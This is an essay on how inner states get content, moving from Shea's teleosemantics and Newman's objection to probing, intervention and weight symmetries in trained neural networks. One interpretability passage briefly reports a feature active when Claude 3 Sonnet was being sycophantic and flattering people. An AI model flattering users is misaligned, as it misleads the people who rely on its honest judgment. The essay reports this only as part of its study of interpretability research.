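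This is a version of the weak claim. The input-output function is part of what we want to explain, and the contents of the inner states depend on how the system achieves it.

Shea points out that some neuroscientists already work in a similar way. In one kind of experiment, people choose between images while the chance of a reward for each image keeps changing. Researchers list the algorithms that could produce the observed choices. Each algorithm uses certain quantities, such as the reward a person expects, and the researchers scan the brain for areas whose activity follows these quantities from one choice to the next. The method depends on many assumptions, and Shea says not all of them have strong support yet. But it shows that researchers can use evidence from inside the brain to choose between algorithms that fit the same behaviour.

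### How definite content should be

We could also describe A's stored state as representing that an even number of the first two squares are black. On these cards, that is true exactly when the two squares match. Shea would probably say that the state's content is indeterminate between evenness and matching, and that this is harmless because nothing the machine does depends on the difference.

Shea thinks that we should interpret a system's states together. In one of his examples, part of a person's brain judges whether a display of dots is mostly red. One state could represent either that most of the dots are red or that there is more red overall. Another could represent that the reward depends on the first of these conditions or that it depends on the second. Our readings of the two states have to match, because a mixture would explain the person's choices badly.

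Shea treats the frog similarly, saying that its state represents something "flyish" at a particular place. Fodor claims that selection can't distinguish between flies and small, dark things if the two always occur together. Shea replies that it can, because selection is a causal process. Frogs survived because they swallowed something nourishing, and being small and dark doesn't nourish a frog. But he has no way to choose between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and he doesn't think a theory should choose, because the frog is too simple for the difference to matter to it. He expects more definite contents in systems with many interacting parts, because each part has a more specialised job.

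Shea's account is closer to Millikan's than to Neander's, which ties content to what an animal can tell apart. Shea objects that the contents Neander assigns are bad at explaining failure. Suppose a toad moves to a place full of small, dark, moving things that aren't flies. If its states represent only small, dark, moving things, they are all correct, yet the toad does badly. Neander could reply that the toad perceives these things correctly and goes hungry because they aren't food, which also seems a good explanation. Shea's objection works only if we already agree that content is supposed to explain success and failure.

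Shea's tasks depend on history, so he accepts that Swampman's states have no content at first. He tries to make this easier to believe by imagining that lightning creates two monkeys. One reaches for any grape it sees, while the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of the grape. At first, neither monkey has a history that would make one way of reaching correct and the other incorrect. Once the first monkey has eaten a few grapes, its way of reaching has helped keep it alive, and learning has reinforced that behavior. If it misses a grape after that, the miss counts as a failure.

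A swamp creature therefore gets its first contents soon after it starts to interact with the world. On a theory that relied only on evolution, it could live a long life without any. Shea's account also helps with Peters's example of the first animal to have a new kind of inner state. The animal's state can acquire content once running away has saved its life, without waiting for descendants. But the state still has no content during the first escape, so Shea has reduced the problem but not removed it.

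### Shared structure and Newman's objection

Shared structure, like correlation, can explain success. A map is useful because distances between points on it correspond to distances between places, and some brain states seem to work the same way. But there is an old objection to the idea that one thing can represent another by sharing its structure.

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell claimed that all we know about the physical world beyond our perceptions is its structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would amount to knowing almost nothing, and Russell conceded the point. If we say only that some relation gives a collection of things a certain structure, we have said little more than how many things there are, because any collection of the right size has such a relation.

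Newman's argument depends on the logician's idea of a relation as any set of ordered pairs. If four monkeys are ranked from first to fourth, we can assign each one its own pebble in any way we like. We can then define a relation that holds between two pebbles exactly when the first pebble's monkey outranks the second's. Under this relation, the pebbles have the same structure as the monkeys. The four pebbles form 16 ordered pairs, counting each pebble paired with itself, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, relations among them. Of these, 24 are rankings from first to fourth, and we can choose whichever one we need.

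Shea makes the same point about groups of macaques, and says that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already have a structure that corresponds to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India. British surveyors still had to work hard to map India, because they needed a relation that people could use, distance on paper, to correspond to one that mattered to them, distance on the ground.

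Shea places similar restrictions on structures in the brain. The system must respond to the relation between its inner states, and the corresponding relation in the world must matter for its tasks. The correspondence must also help to explain directly how the system succeeds.

Rats have place cells in the hippocampus, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. As a rat explores, the cells for neighbouring spots become linked, so that one tends to activate the other. When the rat is resting, its place cells sometimes fire in a sequence that matches a route it is about to take. Shea simplifies the current evidence and supposes that the rat compares several such sequences and follows the shortest. If one route to the food activates five cells in turn and another activates nine, the rat takes the first. Its brain responds to the links between the cells, and the distances between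 places matter for reaching food. So when one cell activates another, this represents that the two cells' places are close together.

These restrictions exclude many correspondences that might otherwise seem impressive. For example, we can define a relation among vervet monkeys' alarm calls that corresponds to how high off the ground each predator usually is. But the monkeys don't compare the calls, so they don't use this relation. The restrictions exclude even the honeybee's dance, because a bee follows one dance and doesn't use its relation to any other. On Shea's view, the dance gets its content from correlation.

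Shea's account answers Newman's objection well, but it gives up the idea that structure alone can fix what a state represents. The objection depends on a free choice of relation, and Shea removes that freedom by considering what the system responds to and what its tasks require. Some indeterminacy remains, because the links between place cells could correspond to absolute distances or only to relative ones.

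### Are maps in the brain just complicated detectors?

Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, argues that using a structure still doesn't make a state a representation. Ramsey had denied that mere detectors meet his job description challenge, but many philosophers thought that inner maps could, because they work like ordinary maps. Facchin considers what he takes to be the most demanding account of such states, by Paweł Gładziejewski. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, who defend this kind of account, give four conditions:

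- the state has a structure that corresponds to something relevant to the task;
- the system uses this correspondence to guide what it does;
- the system can also use the state "offline", as a rat does when it plans a route before moving;
- the system can detect when the correspondence is wrong.

Facchin claims at least some detectors meet all these conditions. He thinks detectors only pass on causes, as the metal strip in a thermostat does when it bends in the heat and switches off the furnace. If so, a state can meet the conditions and still not be a representation. Like Ramsey, he also warns that counting detectors as representations would make representations far too common.

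A detector can have a structure. A thermostat's strip bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of its positions corresponds to the order of temperatures. This doesn't satisfy Shea, because an ordinary thermostat responds to one position at a time, as a bee responds to one dance, and never uses the relation between two positions. The thermostat also can't use the strip to plan ahead or find out that the strip is wrong. Facchin therefore needs a detector that can do much more.

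But if a detector could do all of these things, we might reasonably conclude that it represents something. Facchin illustrates the failure of detectors with thermostats, smoke alarms and firing pins. These are convincing examples of things that only pass on causes, partly because they can't plan ahead or correct themselves, so they give us no reason to say the same about a detector that can.

Lee and Calder return to the comparison with pumps. Hearts and parts of the ocean's carbon cycle both count as pumps because of what they do, though they are made of very different things. Likewise, if a rat uses something in its brain as a hiker uses a map, we have a good reason to call it a representation. Facchin accepts arguments from such comparisons but thinks a firing pin is the closer comparison. For the rat's place cells, the map seems closer, because firing a rifle doesn't involve comparing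 relations between parts of the firing pin.

Lee and Calder also distinguish whether the four conditions are enough for representation from whether our best theories of the brain need states that meet them. Facchin's argument concerns only the first question. Even if he is wrong, scientists still have to find out how much of the brain works like a map.

### Can the structure of a network narrow down its contents?

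Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, gives structure a larger role. He notes that the same string of bits can be decoded as a picture or as a sound. He argues that conscious brain states can't be ambiguous in this way, and suggests that the relations among a system's inner parts could limit what each part represents.

He measures ambiguity as H(I|R), the uncertainty that remains about the interpretation I once we know the representation R. This uncertainty is about 3.32 bits if ten interpretations are equally likely and zero if only one is possible.

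To test the idea, Lässig trained small neural networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten output units, one for each digit. He shuffled these units and tried to work out which digit each one stood for, using only the strengths of its 50 incoming connections. He calculated how similar the connections were for every pair of units, giving a ten-by-ten grid for each network. He averaged the grids of five networks whose labels he knew. Then, for each of ten other networks, he tried all 3,628,800 orders of the units to find the one that best fitted the average.

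The results depended heavily on how he had trained the networks:

| Training | Output units matched to the right digit |
|---|---|
| With dropout, which switches off random units during training | 100% |
| Standard training | 38% |
| No training | 12% |
| Guessing | 10% |

Both kinds of trained network recognised digits about equally well, so Lässig concludes that ambiguity can vary independently of performance. For standard training, a score of 38% means that the structure removes at least about 12% of the uncertainty, so as much as 2.9 of the original 3.32 bits could remain.

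He also tried the method on smaller groups of units from the dropout networks. With two units it did no better than guessing, because the similarity between two units is the same in both directions. As he added more units, the method did increasingly better than guessing.

In another experiment, Lässig trained a separate network to predict how far each input unit's pixel was from the centre of the image. This time standard training gave the better result, with predictions that accounted for 84% of the variation in distance, against 70% with dropout. He says the reason is unclear.

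Newman's objection doesn't apply to the matching itself, because Lässig chose similarity of connections in advance rather than inventing a relation to fit the answer he wanted. The method could also have failed, and it mostly did for the networks with standard training.

But the objection does apply to the claim that structure determines what the units stand for. The grid by itself shows only that there are ten things with certain similarities. The digits come from the labels on the five reference networks. If somebody had labelled those units with ten musical notes instead, the same method would have matched every unit to a note just as consistently. Similarly, if a sheet of paper has ten unnamed dots on it, we may be able to work out from the distances between them which dot is Cork, but only if we already know that the dots are ten particular Irish towns.

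Lässig recognises part of this problem. He says he really measures H(I|R,C), the uncertainty that remains once we also know the context C, which includes the kind of data and what we are trying to decode. He thinks this limitation is practical, because the context can leave traces in the structure too. A decoder he trained was right about whether a network had learned digits or pictures of clothes 99.8% of the time for dropout networks and 84.3% of the time for the others. He suggests that a decoder trained on many kinds of network might identify the context on its own.

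That decoder had only two options, though, and it learned from networks whose training data Lässig already knew. A more general decoder would also need examples with known contents. So a network's structure can be good evidence of what its states represent, but something else has to fix the contents of the examples first. On Shea's account, the output unit for 3 in a network with standard training can represent 3 just as definitely as its counterpart in a dropout network, because both networks learned the same task and each unit helps its network succeed at it. Lässig's scores would then measure how easily we can recover that content from the connections alone.

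## What a trained network's states are about: training history, decoding and intervention

On Shea's account, an output unit can represent the digit 3 because its network learned to recognise digits and the unit helps it do so. The engineers labelled that unit, so everybody agrees what it should respond to. But most units have no label, and nobody decided in advance what they should respond to. If content depends on purpose, we need to know whether training gives purposes to these inner units or only to the network as a whole.

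### Do a network's parts have purposes?

A network's weights are numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another, and they usually start random. During training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer, works out which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and changes it slightly. Suppose one active unit affects the output through a weight of 0.5, so the output is 0.5 when it should be 1. The error, measured as the square of the difference, is 0.25. A weight of 0.6 would reduce it to 0.16, so the program raises the weight.

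After many such steps, the weights have their current values because those values reduced error. This training history resembles the history that gave hearts the purpose of pumping blood, and engineers can record every step of the training. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that a trained network's task is easier to specify than an animal's, because training improves an explicit measure of success.

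The difficulty is that the error is measured on the whole output. Suppose the output is the sum of two active units' weights and should be 1. If the first weight is 0.5, the program raises it when the second is 0, leaves it alone when the second is 0.5, and lowers it when the second is 0.8. Whether a change to one part is an improvement therefore depends on the rest of the network at that moment.

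A network could even recognise horses perfectly without containing a horse detector. Suppose one unit fires for horses and submarines, another fires only for submarines, and the output subtracts the second unit's activity from the first's. The output is then right for every picture. A larger network could use hundreds of units that each respond to a strange mixture of things, as long as the unwanted responses cancel out.

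The parts may still have purposes. Natural selection also acts on whole animals, and a heart is useful only in a body with blood vessels, yet the heart has a purpose. The history of the unit that fires for horses and submarines explains why it responds to both. Its purpose is apparently to respond to both, and it isn't malfunctioning when it fires for a submarine, because the other unit corrects for that. So training can plausibly give parts purposes, but we can't assume that these purposes match ordinary words such as "horse".

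Some units may have no purpose. If a unit's activity never affects the output, changing its incoming weights can't reduce the error, so this kind of training leaves those weights at their random starting values. Such a unit may still happen to respond to something, but not because the response was useful.

### Which task sets the standard?

Even if a part of a network has a purpose, we have to decide which task it serves. Suppose a language model is given a page from a flat-Earth website that breaks off after "the Earth is", and it continues with "flat". If its task is the training objective, predicting the next word, this is correct, because that is how the page went on. If its task is to answer truthfully, as its designers wanted, it is wrong. If a novelist later uses the model to write dialogue for a flat-Earther, and that use sets the task, "flat" is correct again. An inner state that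 led to the word "flat" would misrepresent the Earth's shape only if the designers' intention sets the task.

Real systems often have several tasks in succession. Harding gives the example of BERT, a language model that first learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. Engineers can then train it further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Harding also cites GPT-3, which can take on a new task from a description or a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Harding finds it unclear whether taking on a task this way counts as the kind of learning that gives a system a task in Shea's sense.

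Baker and colleagues mention a similar case from biology, a brain region that helps people read but may have evolved to represent faces and objects. Nobody would say that readers are misusing it. A later use can apparently give a state new content, but it is unclear how established that use must be.

Harding avoids the choice by stipulating a task and asking what a network's states represent relative to it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that building the task into the conditions for representation makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful in explanations. Stipulating a task is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know why a network fails at it. But we can't use this approach to determine whether the states had any content before the engineer chose the task, which is what theories based on purpose were meant to explain.

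### Word embeddings

Word embeddings are a good test for these theories. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands in for a word inside a network. In a simple case, training adjusts the lists so that the network can predict which words occur near each other. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", end up with similar lists.

We can try to apply Millikan's theory by treating the table of embeddings as the producer and the layers that make the prediction as the user, whose purpose is to predict nearby words. Using the embedding for "cat" helped these layers do so because "cat" often occurs near words like "purred". So the embedding seems to represent which words occur near "cat", rather than anything about cats.

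Facts about cats also help to explain the network's success, but only by affecting what people write, as when people write "the cat purred" because cats purr. Shea's requirement that an explanation be unmediated would therefore favour the content about words. Mollo and Millière suggested in 2023 that a network's states can represent things other than language only if its task involves the world. As Harding reports, they think recent methods of tuning language models encourage such tasks. For example, if people reward a model for true answers about cats, facts about cats matter to its success in a way they don't when it only has to predict text.

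It is also hard for an embedding to be wrong on a particular occasion, because the table supplies the same list of numbers for "bat" whether the sentence is about cricket or caves. The network computes a later state from the whole sentence, so that state could be wrong if it fit the animal when the writer meant the piece of wood.

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) classes embeddings as statistical encodings, which capture regularities in data, and contrasts them with states that can misrepresent. A state misrepresents, in Wu's sense, only if its failure counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. Wu also argues that teleosemantics can't explain how a system first comes to represent, because it assumes a system already organised to do so. On Dretske's account, for instance, a creature must already have the right causal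 organisation before learning can give any of its states the function of indicating something.

For an artificial network, this assumption seems fairly harmless. Before training starts, engineers build layers that pass signals to one another, and we can describe those layers without mentioning content. But Wu is right that we still need to know when, if ever, training turns a signal into a representation.

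### Reading a property off the activations

Few researchers who study language models have tried to reconstruct what each part is for. From about 2015, many used probes instead. Suppose they want to know whether a network represents which words are nouns. They label the words in a collection of sentences, run the sentences through the network, and record its activations, the activity levels of its units. They then train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations, and test it on sentences it hasn't seen. If it does well, the activations carry information about which words are nouns.

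But the probe may have computed the answer itself. In the four-input circuit, the raw inputs determine whether the first two match, even though no gate has compared them yet. A probe that only applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the inputs can get this right on at most 12 of the 16 rows. A probe with a few hidden units can get all 16 right by learning to compare the first two inputs itself.

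The same thing can happen in a large network, because its activations preserve most of the information in its input. A strong enough probe could therefore decode almost any property of a sentence from almost any layer.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A probe's results depend partly on the probe itself, not only on the states it reads. To measure what a probe can do by itself, they gave it a control task in which each word has a random label that stays the same in every sentence. For example, "dog" might always count as a verb and "run" as an adjective. Knowing the grammar doesn't help with these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.

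A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a complex probe gets 96% of real labels right and 90% of random ones, while a simple probe gets 94% and 60%. The complex probe's selectivity is only 6 points, so its 96% accuracy is weak evidence about the network. The simple probe's selectivity is 34 points, which gives us more reason to think the activations made the task easy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a way to tell whether a network's activations encode a property.

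### What do control tasks show?

Control tasks measure whether a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, which is only an indirect sign that it could have learned the property itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises choosing probes by selectivity because this favours probes that are bad at memorising. On this view, we should prefer a more complex probe whenever it is more accurate, since a simple one may miss what the network has learned, for example when predicting which words in a sentence depend on which others.

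The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 74.48% of random part-of-speech labels right. That score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success with random labels must come from the probe alone. The criticism is fair, because the probe has to recognise each word before it can recall the word's label, and some activations may make words easier to recognise than others do.

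Researchers can sometimes prevent memorising in a simpler way. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied how language models count the characters in words, and tested its probes only on words that were not in their training data. A probe that had memorised a count for each training word could not have used those counts on the test words. The paper argues that control tasks therefore don't apply. It also uses the simplest possible kind of probe.

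*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted control tasks to rule out a particular shortcut. The researchers trained probes to predict when patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting how early a state came. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

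The dispute about complex probes comes partly from asking two different questions. One is how much information a layer carries, and for that a more accurate probe is better, however it works. The other is whether the next layer could use the information. For this second question, Harding treats the probe as a stand-in for the later layers, and suggests that researchers exclude probes that memorise because the later layers presumably don't work by memorising.

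Baker and colleagues found similar differences when they compared what neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers mean by "representation". They distinguish four things that may be true of an inner state:

- It carries information, because it varies with something in the world.
- The information is useful for the system's goals.
- The information is in a usable format, so that later stages could read it.
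- The system actually uses it.

The signals leaving the retina contain useful information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them a lot before it can easily read off the object. A rat's brain, by contrast, might contain an easily readable signal for the texture of a maze's walls that doesn't help the rat reach the food. The same signal becomes useful if the rat decides to climb out. A successful simple probe can show that information is in a usable format, but not that the system uses it.

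### Why researchers turned to intervention

One circuit described earlier has an inner state that registers whether the first two inputs match but has no effect on the answer. A probe would read perfectly from this state whether they match. To find out that the state has no effect on the answer, we have to change it and see that the output stays the same.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with a network that learned to play the board game Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes on the network's activations to identify which squares held black or white tiles. They then changed the activations so that the probe's output for one square switched from black to white, and the network's next moves fitted the changed board. This is much better evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, because it shows that the state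 helps determine the network's moves as a record of the board should.

Researchers can also start with intervention. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues in which a language model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researchers corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Some activations in a middle layer were especially important. The researchers could alter that layer to make the model produce text that placed the tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it.

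But the altered model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would surely make that connection. So the researchers had found something that affects many of the right outputs, but its effects were too narrow for it to be an ordinary belief about where the tower is.

Chalmers relates these methods to two principles that many theories use to assign content. Under an information principle, a state represents something if it correlates with that thing in the relevant conditions, perhaps those of evolution or training. Under a use principle, roughly, a state represents something if it leads to processing and behaviour directed at that thing. Probing relies on the information principle, and experiments like the Eiffel Tower one rely on the use principle.

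Chalmers thinks that accounts of content based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract contents such as addition or democracy. Accounts based on use do better with abstract contents but often leave them indeterminate. He notes that philosophers increasingly combine the two.

They don't always point to the same content, though. In 2024, researchers found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when text or pictures showed the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Information and use agree here, although Chalmers notes that other bridges could activate the feature too. Another feature was active when the model was being sycophantic. The model may have represented sycophancy, or the feature may simply have been part of what made it flatter people, just as a person can flatter somebody without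 thinking about flattery.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding's 2023 framework combines probes with interventions. Its three conditions are that the activations carry information about a property, that the system uses this information for its task, and that the activations can misrepresent the property. Geiger and colleagues applied these conditions to the four-input circuit.

For the information condition, Harding requires a probe that succeeds on new inputs. The information that the activations *h* carry about a property *Z* is I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), where H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty left once we know the activations. A probe's average prediction error, in bits, can't be lower than H(Z|h). For example, if nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, so if a probe's error is 0.2 bits, the activations must carry at least 0.8 bits about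 whether a word is a noun or a verb.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers remove some of that information from its activations and check whether the output gets worse in the way they would expect. Suppose a model continuing "The man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should make the two words about equally likely. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but this doesn't show that it had been using that information.

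The intervention also has to preserve information about other properties, which is difficult because the same activations can carry information about many of them. Harding suggests training probes for the other properties and checking that their predictions stay about the same. One popular method removes whatever a linear probe can use to detect the target property, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. But this may also remove information about other properties, and a nonlinear probe can sometimes still detect the target property.

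To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because an inner state represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we change the state so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, keep everything else as constant as we can, and check whether BERT now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical. If it does, we have evidence that the state misrepresented the word.

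Not everyone accepts the third condition. *Representation in large language models* drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success or failure by themselves. Chalmers considers the possibility of error a requirement for any good theory of content, not a principle for working out what a state represents. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) keeps the condition but tests it in the opposite direction. Researchers take activations that carry information about a property, insert them while the network processes an input without that property, and see whether the network becomes more likely to treat the input as having it.

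That test shows that researchers can produce errors, while Harding's is meant to find errors that the network makes on its own. Harding's test seems more useful for explaining failures, but it needs a true label to use as the target when correcting the state. The state was wrong about "waltzes" if we are testing for "noun", but right if we are testing for some odd property that "waltzes" shares with verbs. Harding accepts that the three conditions give little guidance on how to make content definite, and that a state's content may be indeterminate between two properties if we can't change the information about one without changing the other.

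### A horse detector, or a detector of horses and cows at night?

The disjunction problem arises again here, and an example with invented numbers shows what kinds of evidence bear on it. Researchers show a network 10,000 pictures, of which 950 show horses, 50 show cows at night, and 9,000 show other things, including cows by day. One unit fires for all the horses and all the cows at night, and for nothing else. The unit could be a horse detector for which 50 of 1,000 firings (5%) are false alarms, or a perfect detector of "horse or cow at night".

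The unit's firing matches the disjunction more closely than it matches "horse". In these pictures, the unit carries about 0.47 bits of information about whether the picture shows a horse or a cow at night, but only about 0.42 bits about whether it shows a horse. The same would be true of any detector that gives false alarms. So researchers who look for states that occur when and only when a horse is present will overlook a horse detector that makes mistakes. They may also conclude that the unit has two meanings when it has one and is sometimes wrong.

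Baker and colleagues describe a similar case in people, who sometimes see electrical outlets as faces. Suppose a brain region responded to outlets exactly as it does to faces. If only information matters, the region represents "face or outlet" and is never wrong. If its task is to identify other people, it misrepresents the outlets. But Baker and colleagues add that this approach can't settle disagreements about what the task is.

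For the network, we can look at how the engineers labelled cows at night during training.

| Cows at night in the training pictures | Effect on the unit | What this suggests it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "cow" | Firing for them tended to increase the error | "Horse", with mistakes that training failed to remove |
| Labelled "horse" by accident | Firing for them tended to reduce the error | "Horse or cow at night" |
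| There were none | No effect | Either |

If there were none, Fodor's objection to Dretske applies again, because training would have favoured either kind of detector equally.

Even when the labels are right, training may not eliminate false alarms. Suppose the network can't distinguish the animals in the dark, one in five of them is a horse, and the engineers set a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and 20 for a missed horse. Firing then has an average penalty of 0.8, because it produces a false alarm four times out of five. Not firing has an average penalty of 4, because it misses a horse one time in five. Training will therefore favour a unit that fires for every animal in the dark. Like the vervet monkeys' eagle call, the unit can represent "horse" even though most of those firings are false.

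The unit's effects on the rest of the network give us different evidence. Suppose the network labels 48 of the 50 cows "horse", but labels 45 of those 48 "cow" when researchers switch the unit off. This is what we would expect if the unit misrepresented the cows as horses. Suppose instead that another unit registers darkness, and that the network gives "horse" and "cow" equal probability when both units are active. Then the later layers use the first unit's signal as compatible with either animal, which fits the disjunction better.

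A defender of the disjunction could say that in the first case the unit was right and the later layers misused its signal. Baker and colleagues allow for such errors. For example, a person wearing glasses that shift everything to one side has plenty of information about where things are, but she reaches for them in the wrong place. This explanation seems worse for our network, though. If the later layers always treat the signal as a sign of a horse, the content "horse" explains both why the network usually succeeds and why it fails with the cows. With the content "horse or cow at night", we would still have to explain why the layers use only half of it.

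### Defining error by predictions or by later corrections

Perhaps we can define error without referring to training history. One proposal is that a state is mistaken only if it leads the system to make bad predictions. Suppose a system's "horse" unit fires in response to a dark shape. If the system then predicts that a torch is equally likely to reveal brown fur or black and white patches, the unit apparently means "horse or cow at night". If the system confidently predicts a horse and the torch reveals a cow, the state was mistaken.

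This proposal has the advantage of applying to things that never mattered to anybody's survival. A person can mistake a comet for a star even if no ancestor ever benefited from telling them apart. The proposal also fits how researchers test a feature like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, since they predict what the model will say if they amplify the feature.

But a prediction has content too. If a state predicts brown fur, we have to explain what makes the prediction about brown fur and not "brown fur, or black and white patches at night". We could avoid this by considering only predictions that the system compares directly with its next input, as a language model's training compares the predicted word with the actual one. But then the standard applies only to predictions about words. Someone who knows the stories well can predict what people will say about Santa Claus and still wrongly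 believe he exists.

Another proposal is to interpret the state by how later learning changes the response. Suppose the unit fires for a cow at night, somebody points out the horns, and the unit then stops firing for such cows. We could say that the first firing was an error because later learning removed the response. If later learning strengthens the response instead, the unit was detecting horses or cows at night all along. This gives an answer even when the original training included no cows at night.

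The trouble is that content would then depend on future events. Suppose two exact copies of the network respond to the same picture in the same way, and the following week engineers correct one and delete the other. On this proposal, the first network made a mistake, but nothing made the second network's response a mistake. A network whose weights never change again could not make errors. If a careless teacher later rewarded the network for calling a cow a horse, that response would become correct. Past training has a related problem with accidental labels, but unlike a later correction, it can help explain why the unit fires now.

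Knowing what makes the unit fire and what it causes could be enough for many engineering purposes, even if it leaves something to find out about the unit's content. If the unit's activity always pushes the later layers toward the answer "horse", engineers can try to stop it from firing for cows. If another part of the network uses the unit to detect animals in the dark, they may do better to leave it alone and change how the final layers use it. But they would call either change a repair only because they already think "horse" is the wrong answer for a cow.

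## Networks with the same behaviour and different internal states

An engineer who wants to repair the horse detector is working on one particular network. A second network trained from different random weights may label every picture the same way without containing a horse detector. We can see how this is possible in a small network that only returns the two numbers it receives.

Each of the network's two layers multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. In version one, both matrices have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so neither layer changes its input. In version two, the first matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the second has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). If the inputs are *a* and *b*, the first layer computes 2*a* + *b* and *a* + *b*. The second layer recovers *a* by subtracting *a* + *b* from 2*a* + *b*, and *b* by doubling *a* + *b* and subtracting 2*a* + *b*.

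Multiplying the second matrix by the first confirms this for all inputs at once:

- first row: (1×2 − 1×1, 1×1 − 1×1) = (1, 0)
- second row: (−1×2 + 2×1, −1×1 + 2×1) = (0, 1)

The product leaves every input unchanged, so the two versions have exactly the same input-output function. But their hidden states, the numbers passed from the first layer to the second, are quite different.

| Input | Hidden state in version one | Hidden state in version two | Output of both |
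|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (3, 5) | (3, 5) | (11, 8) | (3, 5) |

Researchers often compare hidden states by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two states point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The hidden states for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0 in version one and (2×1 + 1×1) / (√5 × √2), or about 0.95, in version two. Someone who looked only at the hidden states might conclude that the first network treats these inputs as unrelated and the second treats them as nearly the same.

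Whether the difference in geometry between the hidden states is also a difference in content depends on what we treat as the vehicles. Suppose the inputs are the prices of a coffee and a cake. In version one, the first hidden unit gives the price of a coffee. In version two, it gives the price of two coffees and a cake, and the second layer uses this to work out the price of one coffee. On Shea's account, the first hidden unit therefore represents different things in the two versions. But if we treat each pair of hidden units as a single vehicle, both pairs represent the two prices, in different formats.

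### How much the inside can vary

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that this freedom is general. Let *W*₁ and *W*₂ be the matrices of any two-layer linear network, and let *Q* be any matrix with an inverse, *Q*⁻¹, that undoes its effect. If we replace *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, the two changes cancel and the output stays the same. The matrix *Q* with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) turns version one into version two.

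Braun and colleagues also worked out every combination of weights that solves a given task as well as possible, and found that the hidden states can have almost any arrangement. In one simulation, a network learned where items belong in a hierarchy. The researchers chose weights that made a plot of its hidden states look like an elephant, without changing any of the network's answers. They also took a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden activity for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants. Its predicted label for every training image stayed the same.

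Two networks can also have the same hidden states and behave differently. If we keep version one's first layer but make the second layer swap the two numbers, the network turns (3, 5) into (5, 3) with the same hidden states as version one. Similar hidden states are therefore weak evidence that two networks compute the same function. Braun and colleagues tested how well one network's hidden states predict another's, a common way to compare networks with brains. The result depended mainly on the kind of solution each network used, and much less on whether the two networks had the same input-output function.

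Braun and colleagues also trained a linear probe on one network's hidden states, then moved the network's weights through a series of equally good solutions. The probe soon stopped working, although the network's behaviour never changed. Neuroscientists have found that activity in animals' brains can drift while behaviour stays stable. Braun and colleagues point out that such drift needn't mean the brain has started to compute something different.

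### What would favour one arrangement over another

Further tests of behaviour, including performance on new data, can't rule out the stranger arrangements, because our two versions give the same output for every input. Noisy inputs don't distinguish them either, because if (1, 0) arrives as (1.1, 0), both versions output (1.1, 0). Braun and colleagues prove that, for two-layer linear networks, error on new data and error from input noise depend only on the product of the two matrices, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product.

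Noise in the weights affects the two versions differently. Suppose a fault adds 0.1 to the weight from the first hidden unit to the second output. For the input (1, 0), the second output should be 0. The fault makes it 0.1 in version one, where the hidden unit's activity is 1, and 0.2 in version two, where the activity is 2.

With suitably scaled noise in both layers, the expected extra error grows with the sum of the squared hidden activities and the squared second-layer weights. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), this sum is 2 + 2 = 4 in version one and 7 + 7 = 14 in version two. Braun and colleagues prove that the similarity between the hidden states for any two inputs is the same in every network with the lowest possible sum. They suggest that, because connections in the brain are noisy, a need to tolerate such noise could explain why brains and artificial networks sometimes have similar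 representations.

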